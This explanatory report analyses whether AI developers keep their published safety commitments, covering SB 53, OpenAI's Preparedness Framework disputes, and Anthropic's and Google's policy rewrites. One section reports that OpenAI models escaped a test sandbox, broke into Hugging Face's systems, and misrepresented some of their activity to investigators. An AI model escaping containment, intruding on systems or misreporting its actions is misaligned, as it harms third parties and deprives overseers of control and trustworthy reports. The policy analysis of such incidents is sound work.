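In early July 2025, Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered three written questions in Parliament about the Seoul commitments. One, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was about what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark replied on 7 July without saying whether Google had complied. She wrote that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements". She also welcomed a recent Google framework on deception in AI models and said the AI Security Institute was in discussions with Google DeepMind and other developers.

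The other answers were much the same. When asked whether ministers would talk to Google about compliance, Clark repeated this text almost word for word, according to Parallel Parliament. When she was asked how the government would help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments, her answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included no means of enforcement.

The government could easily have found out whether and when the AI Security Institute had received the model, because the institute is part of the department that Clark was answering for. The government may have had a reason to keep this confidential, but the public had to wait until Google told TIME almost eight weeks later.

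The dispute depended on when Google had finished its tests, who had tested the model before the release, and what Google meant by "deployment", but without an adjudicator, nobody could require it to say. Google could call the accusation "inaccurate" without specifying what was wrong with it. It also never had to choose between arguing that the experimental release didn't count, so no report was due in March, and accepting that it did count and defending the delay. An adjudicator could also have set a reporting deadline for future releases, whereas the lawmakers had to ask Google to set one voluntarily.

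More than a year later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Her House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is dated 4 September.

### Have companies since published reports on release day?

Some of Google's competitors have published safety reports on time, but not consistently. OpenAI published a report for its o3 and o4-mini models on the day of their release in April 2025, and did the same for GPT-5 that summer. Earlier in the year, it had been as slow as Google, publishing the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still published no safety report for it by the end of August, according to TIME. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April,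 but critics found it about as lacking in detail as Google's.

Google's later record is harder to judge from the company's website. Google DeepMind lists two newer versions of its safety framework there, from September 2025 and April 2026, and offers a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. A separate report on one model is an improvement on a single technical report for a whole family. But the site doesn't give the report's publication date or a schedule for future reports, so it doesn't show that Google now reports on release day. California law now requires developers of frontier models to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new model.

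## What changes when the law requires a company to follow its own framework?

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework can also be breaking California law. The law, SB 53, lets the state's attorney general take a suspected breach to court, whereas voluntary frameworks have no adjudicator. But companies still write the frameworks, and the law doesn't require them to write clearly. The first two disputes were about OpenAI. In February 2026 critics said that it had left out safeguards its framework required, and they had the better reading of the text. In July they said that one of its models seemed to have reached the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development. They had a reasonable case, but by then OpenAI had published a separate framework for legal purposes, which contains no promise to halt.

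### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties therefore don't apply to a start-up with a huge model but less revenue, or to a rich company whose models all took less computing power, however capable they are.

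Each large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the legislative summary on CalMatters, and must comply with it. The law lists subjects the framework has to cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, but leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company. A company can therefore break the law by doing something that would be legal for another company whose framework promised less.

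A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. It has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Gallagher doubts that the sum deters anyone, given that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion. A $1 million fine is about the same share of that as 14 cents is of $100,000. A company might fear the fine less than a public finding that it broke its own safety rules.

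New York and the European Union have similar rules, which also leave most of a framework's content to the company. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under the agreed changes, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to either OpenAI dispute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories send their full frameworks and reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide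 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The disputed line in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out many of its duties in a table with a row for each level of capability. One column describes the risk of severe harm at that level, and the next gives "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". In the row for High cybersecurity capability, one of the four guidelines reads:

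> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment […] for large-scale internal deployment"

The omitted words are a reference to an appendix. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex this High rating when it released the model on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI guarded against misuse by customers by delaying full access for developers and limiting the riskiest cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. The disputed guideline covers a different danger, that a model will act against OpenAI's wishes while staff use it inside the company. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of lacking the safeguards against this second danger.

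OpenAI came close to admitting this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring doesn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the guideline applied, OpenAI had probably not met it, so the dispute is mostly about whether it applied.

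The Midas Project reads the line as requiring the safeguards as soon as the company uses a model with a High cybersecurity rating internally on a large scale. The line contains no other condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

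OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards only for models with High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work on their own for long stretches. Those words do appear in the table, but in the column on risks. That column describes two dangers. Attackers could use the model to carry out more cyberattacks, or the model itself, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get around OpenAI's controls. The safeguards against misuse match the first danger, and those against misalignment match the second. If the second danger arises only with autonomy, it is natural to think that the safeguards against misalignment are required only then too.

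This argument is better than the critics acknowledged. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, interpreted the line as the Midas Project later did, but qualified that interpretation with "probably".

Two other passages count against OpenAI, though. The appendix on misalignment lists claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and there would be little reason to list it if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy. A second table separately proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. The cybersecurity guideline would add very little to this if it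 also depended on autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading is better because it gives each passage a distinct purpose, although OpenAI could answer that the appendix is only illustrative and that long documents often contain repetition.

### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's own reading of its framework, it was in compliance only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI used proxies because it had no robust tests for the ability itself, as it acknowledged in the system card.

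The evidence in the card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote that its own tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

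OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. On autonomy, it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability, and it didn't apply the safeguards. If it had treated autonomy the way it treated cybersecurity, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards on either reading. OpenAI can reply that the model had passed every threshold in its cybersecurity tests, whereas the autonomy proxies suggested that the model lacked the ability. The framework doesn't resolve this, because it calls for "holistic judgment" and doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that an ability is missing.

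### Can a system card settle what an earlier document means?

OpenAI published the framework in April 2025 and explained the line almost ten months later, in a note in the system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI's account of what it meant is some evidence, but the company published that account on the same day as the model it concerned, when it had an obvious interest in the narrower reading. An email or draft from April 2025 that mentioned the autonomy condition would be far more convincing.

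Contracts and punitive laws offer conflicting analogies for how a court might read a framework. Courts usually read a contract as a reasonable reader would, and they may interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the critics. With a punitive law, they sometimes resolve real doubt about its meaning in favour of the accused. A framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the company writes it and the state can impose penalties for breaking it.

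When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides. But everyone agreed that it covered GPT-5.3-Codex, and the framework assigns no one to interpret its guidelines. OpenAI's leadership can change the text after the group reviews a proposal, and SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A note announcing a future change does not itself amend the framework. It would be fairest to let OpenAI adopt the narrower rule for later models by amending the framework, and to judge GPT-5.3-Codex by the words in force at the time.

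The ban on misleading statements gives critics a second, weaker argument. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which was untrue if the misalignment guideline applied. But it explained its narrower reading later in the same document, so it could plausibly claim to have acted in good faith.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

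### Did OpenAI's models reach the Critical level?

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, several experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, a model meets the definition in either of two ways:

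- With tools but without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

As it does for self-improvement, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

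| Condition | Publicly known facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws "of all severity levels" | The models exploited at least one unknown flaw, but its severity is unclear | Not shown |
| "Many" critical systems | The incident mainly involved two companies | Not shown |
| No human intervention | The models reportedly operated independently for days | Yes |
| "Novel strategies" | OpenAI gives attacks on newly found flaws as an example of novel operations | Probably |
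| "Hardened targets" | OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" | Unclear |
| Only a high-level goal | The models had a test to pass, and nobody chose Hugging Face as a target | Probably |

The first definition is hard to apply to a single incident. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading of the text put the models at Critical, but conceded that OpenAI could dispute the meaning of "of all severity levels". The definition might require evidence that a model could exploit a more serious class of flaw than those in the Hugging Face breach.

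The second definition fits the facts better, and OpenAI's strongest objection would be about the word "hardened". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face therefore had working defences, but this doesn't show how strong they were. A critic could also point to OpenAI's own network, since OpenAI lists its own infrastructure alongside military and industrial systems when it describes the risks at the Critical level.

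OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters for the test, but that is no defence, because the framework calls for measuring dangerous capabilities with versions of a model that hardly ever refuse.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said that OpenAI was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. That was a fair answer in the first week, when OpenAI may not have known enough to decide. But because OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, postponing that decision also postpones the duty to halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

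Even a clear finding would not have settled how much development OpenAI had to halt. The framework doesn't specify whether "further development" means work on the model concerned or on all of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's pause after the breach covered only parts of its frontier-model development. Read literally, the framework also lets the halt end once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them yet, although another section requires sufficient safeguards during development.

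Johnston's better accusation went back to February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High for cybersecurity. If the models could operate independently for days, they seemed to have the long-range autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex had supposedly lacked. Even OpenAI's own reading would then require the misalignment safeguards, as long as it was using the models internally on a large scale. OpenAI could still argue that a test isn't a deployment, or that it discovered the models' autonomy only through the incident.

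### Which framework does the law enforce?

SB 53 may not cover the promise to halt. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the company's framework under California law. The new document uses the Critical definition almost word for word for its highest level of cybersecurity risk, but it has no clause about halting. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels", which OpenAI itself determines.

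The Preparedness Framework is still in force as company policy, and OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach, but OpenAI clearly assigned the legal role to the new document. A lawyer could argue that the Framework is also legally binding because the new document says the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", though a description of practices is weaker than a promise.

This may explain why Nolan called the commitments in the Preparedness Framework legally binding in February and voluntary in July. The OpenAI statements she quoted in February didn't dispute that SB 53 applied to the framework. The February accusation is therefore more likely to succeed under the law than the accusation about halting, even though the July incident was far more serious.

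Anthropic had earlier separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

Companies have a legitimate reason to do this, since their lawyers would advise them to make fewer ambitious safety promises if every one became enforceable. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. The drawback is that a company can obey the law by following the weaker of its two documents.

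Making OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binding would not have removed the company's discretion. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions under the framework, "including accepting any residual risks", and may act without the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse those decisions but doesn't have to. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework doesn't ensure that OpenAI will reduce any risks. A chief executive who knowingly released a risky model could still be complying with the framework on many points.

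### What California has done

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers models that deceive their developer outside a test designed to bring out such deception, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The breach arguably belonged in this category, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, and outside investigators found that the models had misrepresented some of their activity.

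The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the incident by September, and at the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is a harm to the community that the state can ask a court to stop, and the state can prove one without showing that a company broke its framework.

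A subpoena can obtain evidence that decides disputes like these two. That evidence could include messages from April 2025 about the autonomy condition, the results of the proxy tests, and any discussion of whether the July models were Critical. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had much less freedom. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although the company had detected irregular activity as early as May, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were.

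A court could also rule on what "in conjunction with" or "hardened" means, and companies would then have to follow the ruling. But the judge would have little guidance, because neither OpenAI nor the law has defined "hardened".

SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to check routinely whether companies follow their frameworks. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Midas Project could make its February accusation only because OpenAI had described its own monitoring in the system card, so a company that disclosed less would have been harder to accuse.

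## Does changing a principle count as breaking it?

Rewriting a principle rarely breaks it, because few sets of principles include a promise not to change them. But a company can break its own rules for making changes, and it can let down people who relied on the old text. Since 2025, Google has deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI has published new principles that omit its promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and help that rival instead. None of these changes clearly violated the clause being changed. Anthropic kept the best records of the three, but the entry for its biggest change is the least detailed in its change log.

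### Three different accusations

The simplest accusation is that a company broke the text in force at the time, and amending the text later doesn't undo that breach. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported that it had finished its latest model evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. It then extended the limit to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing, but the evaluations were still late under the old text.

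A company may instead change its principles shortly before doing something the old version would have forbidden. It hasn't broken the old principle, because that principle no longer applied when it acted. If a town council repeals a parking ban one evening and its members park there the next morning, nobody has parked illegally. Residents can still ask whether the council followed its procedure for repeals, and they can reasonably doubt that it will keep its other rules when they become inconvenient.

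Finally, a company may withdraw a text when no particular conduct is at issue. This violates the text only if the company had promised to keep it. Google warned that its list of exclusions "may evolve". OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its Charter would guide it "throughout" the development of AGI, and included no procedure for amending it. Withdrawing the Charter before anyone has built AGI would therefore be closer to a breach than Google's deletion was.

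### Google's deletion of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google published revised principles without the passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, relied on screenshots for the old wording. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports that Google replaced its exclusions on weapons and surveillance with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Under the new wording, Google can build a weapon if it considers the oversight appropriate.

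Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post, writing that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also described a "global competition" for AI leadership but didn't mention the promises on weapons and surveillance, Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reported. *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions*, from Senator Markey's office, complained that the closest the post came to mentioning them was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

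The complaint about drone footage concerned a request from July 2024, so the deletion doesn't affect it. In May 2026, Nolan covered Google's agreement to let the military use Gemini on classified networks. That agreement came more than a year after Google deleted the pledge, so it can't have broken the pledge. The gap is also too long for the timing alone to show that Google deleted the pledge to win that contract. Critics have a better case about disclosure, because Google explained why it had new principles but didn't say which promises it had dropped.

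### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times since publishing the first version (Anthropic, 2023). The table compares that version with Version 2.2 (2025) and Version 3.4 (2026).

| Version | What Anthropic promises if safeguards aren't ready | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
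| 2.2, May 2025 | To "pause training" of models as capable as the one that needs the safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | To delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments | In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic had weakened the promise before dropping it. In a footnote to the first version, it rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, making its promises conditional on what competitors did.

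Anthropic removed the general promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

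The change broke the old promise only if Anthropic was already required to pause, and there is no good public evidence that it was. On 10 February, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, though it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder. Even if the model had passed that threshold, version 2.2 required only security measures that Anthropic had already activated and a written argument that it had dealt with the risks.

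But later events made the timing of the rewrite look worse for Anthropic. Version 2.2 required, at minimum, security against theft by states for any model able to cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic determined that it had met its current threshold for such an acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models, so the old requirement might not have applied yet, but it probably would have soon, unless Anthropic had used the exception for reckless competitors.

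Anthropic said openly that it was changing the policy in advance, choosing to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". A critic can say that Anthropic got out of a promise just before it became hard to keep. Anthropic can reply that this was the honest time to do it, since the alternative was to leave in place a promise it no longer expected to keep.

### Two amendments before Claude Opus 4

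Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as the company's first release under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had needed.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define evaluations for the next level, ASL-4, "before we first train ASL-3 models". It dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later pointed out it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied, correctly, that the original promise also covered detailed evaluations for warning signs.

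The release can't have broken a promise that was no longer in force, but the training might have. The commitment covered the development of such models, and Anthropic may have done much of the work on Opus 4 before 31 March. Outsiders would need the training dates to judge this. Anthropic could also reply that it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without ever having established that the model needed them.

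The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the release. Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. Anthropic called the revision minor, but outsiders can't easily check this because it didn't say how many employees the exclusion covered or whether its security would have met the earlier standard.

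### OpenAI's promise to explain its changes

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He also expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before continuing. This is the closest passage to the Charter's stop-and-assist promise, but it only predicts collaboration and doesn't specify what would trigger it.

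Under adaptability, Altman promises that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new document is a good first test of this promise:

- **When:** OpenAI passes, because it dated the document.
- **How:** It fails. Altman doesn't mention the Charter or list any differences from it, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found a shift away from long-term safety towards economic and social questions.
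- **Why:** It passes only in part. Altman writes that the future is unpredictable and that OpenAI is now "a much larger force in the world". He also recalls that an early worry about releasing GPT-2 turned out to be misplaced. None of this explains why the stop-and-assist promise is missing.

OpenAI could reply that the promise covers only later changes, or that nothing has changed because the Charter is still online. The second reply is better, but it leaves OpenAI with two lists that seem to serve the same purpose. The Charter is supposed to contain the principles OpenAI uses "to execute on OpenAI's mission", and the new list contains those that "guide our work". If the Charter still applies in full, the omission didn't break the promise, but if the new list replaces it, OpenAI failed to explain a major change in the same document where it promised to explain changes. OpenAI could settle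 this by stating which text takes priority.

### Can a promise bind someone who is free to rewrite it?

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who are bound only to themselves aren't bound, because they can release themselves. The same argument applies to published principles. Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, but a company that can amend its principles at will can release itself. It can keep a clause until doing so becomes difficult and then amend it, so the clause doesn't bind the company in the situations it was written for.

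Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by rewriting the policy, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

A promise can affect conduct even if its author later withdraws it. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to meet its own ASL-3 standard. The filters exist, though the claim that the policy led to them is the company's own.

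Companies also have good reason to amend policies as they learn. Anthropic found, for example, that evaluating models every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over better ones. But new evidence best justifies a change when it is about the danger or the safeguards. Google's stated reasons were partly about competition. Anthropic had new evidence about how hard it was to measure risk, but it also relied on its competitors' behaviour, which it had considered in 2023 and rejected as an excuse.

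An announced change is also better than a hidden breach. If a company must publish any change before acting on it, its promise amounts to "we will do this, or tell you that we have stopped". This is much weaker than an unconditional promise, but a company can still break it by doing neither. Williams and Freund think it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to keep it and rely on the exception, because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They still worry that dropping the promise makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

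A company that states from the start how it may amend a promise has promised less. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said that changes would need its board's approval and called the commitments its "current best guess". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that the policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. If that is accurate, Anthropic can cite the amendment clause against the charge that it broke its policy, but not against the complaint that its staff oversold it.

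### Records that keep past conduct judgeable

To judge past conduct, a critic needs the text that was in force at the time. Anthropic keeps dated copies of old versions of its principles online, so anyone can check its conduct in 2024 against the wording of 2024. Sometimes records held outside the company also preserve the old wording. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's annual tax filings to reconstruct how its mission changed. OpenAI added the word "safely" in its 2022 statement and dropped it in the 2024 one.

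A change log saves critics from comparing whole documents, but only if it lists what the company removed. Anthropic recorded at the end of the version 2.1 document that it was dropping the commitment to define the next level's evaluations. The summary on its website mentioned only the commitment that replaced it.

Anthropic's change log is weakest for version 3.0. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The entry for 3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which doesn't mention pausing. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, called the move away from the implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic could say that readers can compare the full texts, but a change log is meant to save them that work. Anthropic arguably broke its own amendment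 clause by leaving this change out of the log.

Notice periods would give outsiders time to object and make it harder to change a rule just before breaking it. None of the three companies promises a fixed notice period. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day. SB 53 doesn't require advance notice, since it gives a company 30 days after a material change to publish it.

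The last safeguard is approval by someone other than management. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. The Trust has no vote and can't block these changes, although Anthropic does need its approval for a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too.

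## Can courts treat a published principle as a promise?

US courts can hold a company liable over a published principle, but usually for misleading someone rather than for breaking the principle. General statements of values rarely lead to liability because judges treat them as puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional for anyone to have a right to rely on. Detailed descriptions of what a company does are riskier, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI depends partly on statements that the state says were of this kind. Elon Musk lost the best-known case about an AI developer's founding promises because he sued OpenAI too late, so the court never decided how far those promises are binding.

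### The legal routes

A claimant can argue that a company deceived its customers or investors, broke a contract, or misused charitable assets.

| Claim | Who usually sues | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving consumers | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, customers | A statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices |
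| Deceiving investors | People who bought or sold the company's securities | A materially false or misleading statement, a wrongful state of mind, a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, a loss, and that the deception caused the loss |
| Breach of contract | The other party | An agreement with definite terms, something given in exchange, a breach and resulting harm |
| Breach of charitable trust | Attorneys general, sometimes donors | Assets given for a charitable purpose, and a use of them that departs from it |

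Consumer law is the easiest kind of law for a state to use because an attorney general usually doesn't have to show that any particular customer relied on the statement or lost money. A private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law, however, must have lost money or property.

Contract law is a poor fit for principles that a company posts online, because nobody gives anything in exchange for them. Someone who relied on a clear promise and suffered for it can sometimes sue anyway. For example, a rival might turn down investors because it expects OpenAI to keep its Charter promise to stop competing with it and assist it. But the rival would have to persuade a judge that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable.

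Charitable trust law fits OpenAI better because the company began as a nonprofit. In their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to step in, arguing that OpenAI had let charitable assets be used for private profit. He reached an agreement with OpenAI that October, so the state can enforce a contract as well as charitable trust law.

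To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, a claimant normally has to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it went on repeating the promise after it had stopped complying.

### Which wording counts as puffery

In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard after the company found that he had violated its code of business conduct. A retirement fund sued on behalf of investors, arguing that the company's statements about its ethics had been misleading. The fund didn't have to prove the violation, because Hewlett-Packard had announced it, but it still lost. According to The D&O Diary (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational", so statements about it are not "objectively verifiable". The judges worried that any other rule could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud. They also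 thought investors learned little from the code's publication, since federal rules already expected companies to publish one.

Two years later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached a similar result in a case against the health insurer Cigna. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices for breaking Medicare rules, and in January 2016 it barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare members. Investors pointed to Cigna's ethics code and annual reports, which affirmed the importance of compliance. Judge Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and found the annual reports too generic to rely on.

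Cabranes contrasted Cigna's wording with that of JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. In its prospectus, JinkoSolar had described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock environmental teams, and said it had received no penalties of certain kinds. In 2014 the same court had let investors sue over that passage. The last column of this table gives invented wording that would have been easier to sue over.

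| Wording | The court's view | A version that states a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard's statements about its shared values | Aspirational | "No executive broke this code last year" |
| Cigna: "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do" | Puffery | "Regulators sent us no violation notices this year" |
| Cigna: "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" | Too generic | "We decided every appeal within Medicare's deadline" |
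| JinkoSolar: "Our environmental teams are on duty 24 hours" | Part of a description detailed enough to mislead | Already states one |

Cigna's caution also helped it. Cabranes noted that the company had surrounded its statements with warnings that the rules were complex and changing, which made it sound unsure of its own compliance. AI developers' safety frameworks contain many similar caveats. Anthropic, for instance, called the commitments in its first framework its "current best guess".

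But a statement isn't protected from legal claims just because it appears in a code of ethics. In a case about its protections against harassment, the jewellery company Signet argued after the Cigna ruling that its code was automatically puffery. The trial judge held that Cigna had set no such rule, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*. Signet later settled for $240 million. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen write that courts have since allowed claims over some "boilerplate" statements that lawyers would generally have considered puffery.

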